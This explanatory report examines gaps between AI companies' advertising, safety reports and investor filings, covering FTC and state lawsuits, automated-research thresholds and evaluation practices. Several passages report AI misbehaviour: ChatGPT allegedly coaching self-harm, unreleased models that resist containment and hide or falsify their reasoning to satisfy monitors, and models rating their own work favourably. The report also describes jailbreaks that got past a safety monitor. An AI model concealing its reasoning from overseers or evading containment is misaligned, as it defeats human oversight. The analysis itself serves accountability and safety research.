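The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

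The law allows puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take it as fact. A company may call its chatbot delightful without evidence, but it needs evidence to advertise the chatbot as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised that figure for a tool that detects AI-written text. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

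The FTC also took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Microsoft's phrase "more capable, reliable agents" is closer to puffery than either claim, because it includes no figure or comparison with humans. But a business might reasonably take "reliable" to mean that the agents usually work, and Microsoft would then need evidence that they do.

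A disclaimer elsewhere often fails to correct a misleading advertisement. The FTC reasons that many people read only the headline, so accurate fine print may not change the impression the headline leaves. The legal test is therefore stricter than the consistency test in one respect, because a company whose advertisement and terms are both true can still deceive customers who saw only the advertisement.

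Disclaimers helped OpenAI more in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in a Georgia trial court. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the signs in the conversation that the answer might be wrong. The journalist had access to the real complaint and soon established that the answer was wrong. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence and could not recover damages.

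The ruling does not make disclaimers a general defence. The reader was a professional who knew that ChatGPT could invent things, had a document to check the claim against, and never published it. Many users have neither that knowledge nor such a document. A trial court's decision also does not bind courts in other states.

The ruling also complicates the argument that terms are not estimates. The court gave weight to the warnings because they affected what a reader would believe about ChatGPT's accuracy. A developer that benefits from this reasoning can't easily argue elsewhere that its warnings give readers no information about accuracy.

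### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under state consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities.

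The states link ChatGPT's design to its advertising. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. If a court accepts this argument, a warning not to rely on ChatGPT will carry less weight, because OpenAI will have designed the product to make users trust it despite the warning.

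The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some of the demands would also restrict developing self-improving models unless the developer can show that they are aligned with human values.

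OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

That reply is consistent with calling ChatGPT safe, since people call cars and medicines safe without meaning that they never cause harm. But it leaves open how often ChatGPT fails in the ways the states describe, and whether parents would still have thought it safe if they knew. Levy also reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures reveal little about the few long, troubled conversations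 that matter most to the lawsuits.

Florida had filed the first such case by a state on 1 June, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation of its deceptive trade practices law, and its other claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). It accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

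Florida still has to prove this, and a warning from one employee would not establish what the company as a whole believed. But litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents. OpenAI's could show whether its staff measured how often ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, and whether the people who advertised it as safe saw the results.

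## Claims about AI doing AI research

AI companies advertise their models' skill at AI research to customers and investors, while their own safety rules treat that skill as a danger.

A developer whose models speed up its research can improve its products sooner than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop.

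The same loop worries safety staff. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that faster AI research could by itself speed up all the other threats in the policy, including biological weapons. People would have less time to test each model before the next one arrived, and they might understand less of what was happening. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility" into some of its own processes as Claude speeds up the work. A high capability rating also brings burdensome obligations, and Holden Karnofsky has described the resulting pressure to deny capabilities.

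### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

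In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods in a year, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, it makes two years' progress in one year, and its effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as making researchers twice as productive.

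Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company progressing at twice its old pace would therefore be at Anthropic's threshold but well below OpenAI's Critical one.

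### OpenAI's model that helped to create itself

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and wrote in the system card that it could rule out the High level of self-improvement for the model. OpenAI based this on two tests. In Monorepo-Bench, the model makes changes like those OpenAI's engineers make to a large internal code base, and hidden tests check the result. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the model uses code and records to diagnose 20 real problems, such as an unexplained drop in performance, that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on Monorepo-Bench and slightly worse on OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

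In the launch announcement, OpenAI called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and analyse test results. For example, when one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn, it devised some simple text classifiers, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI described the overall effect as a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams.

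Some headlines said that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls this an overstatement, since other software companies were already using AI for similar jobs. The announcement and the card do not conflict, because a model can help debug its own training without being able to do everything a mid-career engineer does.

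OpenAI praised the model for diagnosing problems in training, among other things, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests the same skill. The announcement presents the model's help as new, but the model did no better on that test than its predecessor. One explanation is that staff worked with the model interactively and could correct it, whereas the test scores single, unaided attempts. The test also has only 20 problems, so it could easily miss a modest improvement.

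A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers, while both tests measure what the model can do alone. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that many of its researchers and engineers felt their jobs had become "fundamentally different" in two months. That doesn't show that each of them had gained the equivalent of a good engineer, but carefully measuring how much more they were getting done would have tested OpenAI's definition better than either benchmark. The finding also covers only one model, so it gives no grounds for ruling out High for GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model that OpenAI released seven months later.

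### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has published more numbers about its own research than OpenAI did in that announcement, and they measure quite different things.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. According to Anthropic's share filing of 26 October, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) also reports, from the filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

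*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported another estimate in September. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

| Anthropic's statement | Period | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code per engineer | Reported in June, against 2021–2025 | Volume of code per quarter |
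| Progress faster, but by less than a factor of 2 | Up to mid-July | Early indicators of overall progress |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | August, against under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | September | Share of contributed code |
| Over 45 times as much code per engineer | July to September, against 2024 | Volume of code per day |
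| Research threshold met | 10 November | Expected future models and overall pace |

The figures of 8 and 45 have different baselines, so they don't show that output grew more than fivefold over the summer. Neither measures whether the code was worth writing. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, one writer guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

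The 26% figure is more relevant to the threshold, because research includes choosing what to try and interpreting the results. But the figure depends on what counts as leading work and on whether Anthropic's models rate their own contribution without bias. A constant bias in Claude's favor would inflate the August figure but would not explain the whole rise from under 1%. A change of rater or criteria between February and August could explain more of the rise.

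### How much faster coding speeds up research

A company can produce far more code without doing research much faster. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time, research would still go only about 1.7 times as fast. For tenfold faster coding alone to double the speed of research, coding would have to have taken about 56% of the time to begin with.

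Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

Progress speeds up by less than research labor does, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and because models also improve when developers train them with more computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labor speed, so making labor four times as fast only doubles it. If better methods provide half of all progress and extra computing power the other half, as in Anthropic's own example, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast,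 assuming computing power grows at the same rate as before.

| Speed-up of research labor | Speed-up of improvements in methods | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (the coding example) | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Tenfold faster coding might raise the overall pace of AI research by only about an eighth. Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of its code is therefore compatible with a finding that progress had not doubled.

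Other figures are harder to reconcile with that finding. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up from internal models at about 12 times. Faster coding alone can't produce that, because 100 hours of work would have to shrink to about eight, and 60 of those hours aren't spent coding. Cotra thinks a speed-up of roughly 10 times is enough to double progress today. That is slightly more than the nine in the table, because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas.

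Self-reports are weak evidence, though. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People may still be just as bad at judging their own speed, even though today's models are far better than the ones in that trial.

Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much faster labor must become to double the rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40-fold and sharply disagrees, guessing that about fivefold would be enough. A genuine 12-fold speed-up would therefore put Anthropic well past its threshold by Redwood's estimate but far short of it by Anthropic's. Some of the disagreement may be about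 definitions, since Redwood's figure means that a researcher does everything five times as fast, whereas "productivity" can also mean producing more output of uneven value.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the longer, private version that went to METR, the outside evaluator. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

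METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

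The public and private versions don't strictly conflict, since a best estimate of 1.97 is below two. But "not yet" sounds like a settled finding, and the private wording shows that Anthropic didn't consider it settled. METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" seems right. OpenAI treated its hacking threshold as met because it couldn't rule that out, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require this approach. If it did, the private report would probably have been enough to trigger the research threshold in August.

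METR also sent staff to work inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, until 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

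METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple split, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That could still satisfy Anthropic's rule, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling.

Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry about an ability this dangerous, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

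The assessment overlapped with a public campaign by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who on 12 September urged the industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Believing that everyone should slow down is consistent with believing that one's own company is speeding up. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

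### Three versions of a warning

Anthropic changed its account to investors twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
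| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based the last statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Yet in the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

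Zinner argues that both statements can be true because the card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. This is a fair reading, and the policy explicitly allows for expectations. But an employee who read only the card could have kept assuming that the company was below the threshold. The second route to the threshold concerns the pace of progress across models, so a system card for a single model is a poor guide to whether the company has reached it.

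Companies have a good reason to rely on forecasts, because benchmarks measure a model after the research behind it has finished, and a company that waits for the scores will apply its safeguards late. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought the existing data already showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

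### Epoch AI's test

Without company data, outsiders have little direct evidence about automated research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says such data comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

Outsiders can test the models on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center.

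On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. These weaknesses are consistent with the calculation above, in which the parts of research other than coding limit overall progress. They also support Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, is not close to replacing its research staff.

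The test is weaker evidence about acceleration. Epoch studies AI but doesn't train frontier models, and much of a developer's work has a built-in check, such as whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. A model that falls short of an employee's standard may still save that employee a lot of time. Anthropic's staff also have internal models that Epoch could not test.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason for caution about the 26% figure, because Claude models supplied the ratings. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would show how large the bias is.

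### What investors must be told

In a registration statement, Anthropic has to describe the same research to the same investors as both a source of growth and a risk, whereas an advertisement for Claude and a safety report on it may reach different readers.

The SEC does not check whether such descriptions are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. Instead, investors can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

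The claim "Claude wrote over 90% of our code" may be accurate, but a company could mislead readers by using it to suggest a tenfold productivity gain when its own staff had measured a much smaller one.

In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as purely hypothetical when it has already occurred. This gives lawyers a strong reason to make changes like Anthropic's of 2 November, when the company went from warning that it might miss an acceleration to acknowledging that it had missed one before. Section 11 applies to the statement as it stood when it took effect, so the last version matters most.

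Anthropic's determination of 10 November is partly an opinion about the future, and the law treats opinions more leniently than statements of fact. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that contradict what a reasonable investor would assume. Congress has also given companies some protection for forecasts, but not in initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to publish all its forecasts, but it does need real evidence behind its determination, even if it keeps that evidence private.

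The SEC has already acted against a company for exaggerating what its AI did. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed human intervention, and that Presto had for a time not disclosed that it was using another company's technology. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but did not fine it.

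Presto's claim was much cruder than anything in Anthropic's filing, but both companies described how work was divided between AI and people. Anthropic disclosed that humans supervised the 26% of research that Claude led. If that supervision took nearly as long as doing the work, the figure would be accurate and still give investors the wrong idea of how much labor Claude had saved.

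## Why teams in one company reach different estimates

Anthropic's two November statements about its AI research threshold could both be true, because the system card covered one model and the filing covered the whole company. Many differences between teams have similarly innocent explanations, but some may come from pressure on the people making the estimates. The main causes are incentives, testing methods, timing, restricted access and wording, and several can affect the same estimate.

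### Incentives

If a company's rules require expensive safeguards once a model reaches some level of ability, the staff who assess the model know that a high rating will trigger that expense. Sales staff don't bear the expense, and a high estimate helps them sell. The two groups may therefore interpret the same ambiguous test results differently.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, has described this pressure. He led the drafting of version 3.0, released in February 2026. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model reached the next thresholds for weapons or AI research. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky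 saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought the public would gain little. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. But he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

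Such pressure matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, and evidence can stay inconclusive for a long time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An assessor can then defend either answer, and the burden that one of them would impose may tip the decision without anyone noticing.

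In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which reduced the consequences of a high rating. Karnofsky argues that people will find it easier to write honest risk reports if certain conclusions no longer carry excessive penalties.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats Karnofsky's account as evidence that companies should not both write their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting standards. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Anthropic had dealt with a temptation to understate risk by committing itself to less, which left it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He did not think it implied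 a failure of governance.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept much of Anthropic's reasoning, including the collective action problem, and prefer an honest policy to commitments the company wouldn't keep. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The critics are right that a company with no duty to pause still has commercial reasons to want a low rating. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its research threshold fits Karnofsky's argument, because such an announcement no longer implied a pause. But this is weak evidence, since Anthropic's research had also sped up during the year.

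### Measurement

Even without pressure, evaluators can underestimate a model if they give it worse tools or fewer attempts than its users will. A product team has good reason to spend weeks improving the prompts and software around a model because customers will judge the result, while an evaluation team may have to test dozens of abilities before a launch date.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous capabilities. Where outsiders could see how a developer had elicited a model's performance, the signs often suggested that it had done so poorly. Three of the examples, one of them from Meta, involve large differences in scores:

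| Test | Developer's result | Other result | Source of the other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR's tests on the same tasks |
| A set of hacking tests, Meta's model | 5% | 100% | Other researchers, with better elicitation |
| AI research test, Google DeepMind | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind's own rescoring, with several attempts |

In the first example, Anthropic gave the newer Sonnet 3.7 a score of 0.24, so changing the tester affected the score far more than changing the model did. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and some of the gap may have a harmless explanation. Meta correctly concluded that its model lacked dangerous hacking ability, but its tests couldn't support that conclusion.

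Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because developers published too little for a systematic comparison. None of the examples compares a safety team with a product team at the same company. They show that a competent team can get a much lower score than the model is capable of, which is enough to explain a disagreement between two teams, but they don't show how often such disagreements occur.

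The analysis also criticised the reasoning in the reports. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests reported. But OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of its threshold or what result would have changed its mind, so two employees could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions. One reader defended strict thresholds, arguing that high scores would exaggerate how useful a model is because the tests leave out long-term memory and continuous learning, which real work requires.

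Developers have since improved some of this. By February 2026, OpenAI was testing dangerous capabilities with software similar to its products and allowing 12 attempts at each hacking contest. It also explained how it chose its hacking tests. It had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required attackers to discover advanced flaws, automate an attack from start to finish and operate consistently, so it chose one test for each skill. But it still allowed only one attempt at diagnosing its own research problems, the practice Stein-Perlman had criticised in tests of AI research. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain its decisions to proceed, and in March Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way.

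The software used to run a model can complicate comparisons. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex had an average success rate of 86% and the older GPT-5.2-Thinking had 100%. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, the newer model scored 80% and the older one 47%. Irregular ran the newer model in OpenAI's Codex tool and the older one in Irregular's own software, which may explain some of the reversal, although the tasks also differed. A team that saw only Irregular's results and a team that saw only OpenAI's would disagree about which model was better at hacking.

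### Timing

An estimate can be accurate when one team makes it but out of date by the time another relies on it. OpenAI took this risk with the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. From December 2025 to January 2026, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the Safety Reasoner, a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers about hacking. They tested it with GPT-5.2-Thinking and later GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had rated neither model High in cybersecurity, but it used the results as evidence that the safeguards were good enough for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High.

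OpenAI acknowledged that a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". This is plausible for the monitor's accuracy, because the monitor reads text and may work about equally well whichever model wrote it. But the harm from each of the monitor's mistakes depends on what the monitored model can do, and tests with a weaker model provide little evidence about that.

In 1,375 hours of looking for universal jailbreaks, the testers found six that worked on all six dangerous requests they had to try. In the remaining time, they found 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something and didn't. OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor took a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, testing a model with the monitor running, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 attempts, it worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests.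 The two tests used different standards, but an employee who knew only about the 1,375 hours would trust the monitor much more than one who knew about the ten hours.

Google may have relied on old tests more directly. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Even if it had not, Google's framework calls for evaluations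 after a "material increase in performance", and the rise in the ARC-AGI-2 score appears to be one.

Safety frameworks also change, and their readers may not find out. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn what had changed. Eight of the revisions had such an account, and they contained 392 material changes:

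| What the developer's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu counts the last two groups as "silent" under a strict standard (64%) and only the last group under a lenient one (30%). Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent.

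Google DeepMind, for example, had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate one research threshold in its definition. It replaced this with substantial acceleration "from historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A team using the old text would check whether progress had doubled, but the new text gives no figure to check. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0, 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard, though it had published marked-up texts showing every edit for five other revisions.

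The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Claude models first classified the changes and Zhu settled disputed cases, but no other person classified them independently. When Zhu had other models reclassify a sample, they disagreed mostly about whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change. The study measures what outsiders can learn, and employees may have fuller notes, so it is only indirect evidence about teams inside a company. It is most relevant to staff who rely on the public announcement, as many in sales or customer support probably do.

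### Restricted access

Some employees know much more than others because they have used unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

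Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Staff and leadership may therefore have different estimates of the same models. But the sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article can't establish how common each view is.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. As Mills reports them, neither reply disputes the gap between the public and unreleased models.

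An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A colleague who worked only with the public models might have been as surprised as anyone outside the company. Being unaware of the research model's abilities does no harm if the colleague writes the terms of service for a public model, but it matters a good deal if the colleague plans the security of the network on which the research model runs.

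Both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would probably widen the gap, because fewer employees would come across those models in their ordinary work. Even people with access may misjudge them. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

Companies have good reason to restrict access to a model, since every additional user could leak or steal something. But they can share conclusions about a model more widely than the model itself. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to staff with what it calls regular clearance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, proposes quick tests before a company gives more teams access to a model. Those teams would then at least start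 with a recent estimate.

### Wording

Two teams can agree on the same wording but interpret it differently. Karnofsky reports that this happened with "ASL-3 security" at Anthropic. Some people believed the company was trying to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders.

The difference between the two standards affected how useful the company's work was. Anthropic had worked hard on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a large file such as a model's weights hard to steal. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met the easier standard even without those limits, and that the harder one was unrealistic in the time available. So one engineer could believe the limits were essential but insufficient, another could believe they exceeded the standard, and both could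 truthfully report progress towards ASL-3 security.

People also disagreed about the word "commitment". A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy firmly bound the company. Karnofsky had always expected the policy to change, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. OpenAI's dispute over "in conjunction with" was similar and came to light only when the phrase's meaning mattered for a particular model.

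### The Boeing 737 MAX

A name can also stay the same while the thing it refers to becomes more powerful. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on this movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's official report on the Lion Air crash of October 2018 found that the new limit let MCAS move the tail much further than Boeing's original safety assessment had stated. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), which quotes the report, adds that Boeing did not update the assessment in time for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reconsider it.

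The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. But the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know, and he recommended leaving oversight of the system to Boeing, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the staff who approved the level of pilot training were also unaware of the change. A US House committee investigation blamed the MAX crashes partly on "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" (House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)).

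The closest parallel with AI is the effect of a rating on later checks. Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation that the analysis classed an unintended MCAS movement as a "Major" hazard, so nobody had to analyse its possible failures further. Boeing reasoned that pilots could counteract the movement. Similarly, a developer that rates a model's capabilities too low may then skip the stricter tests that might have revealed the mistake.

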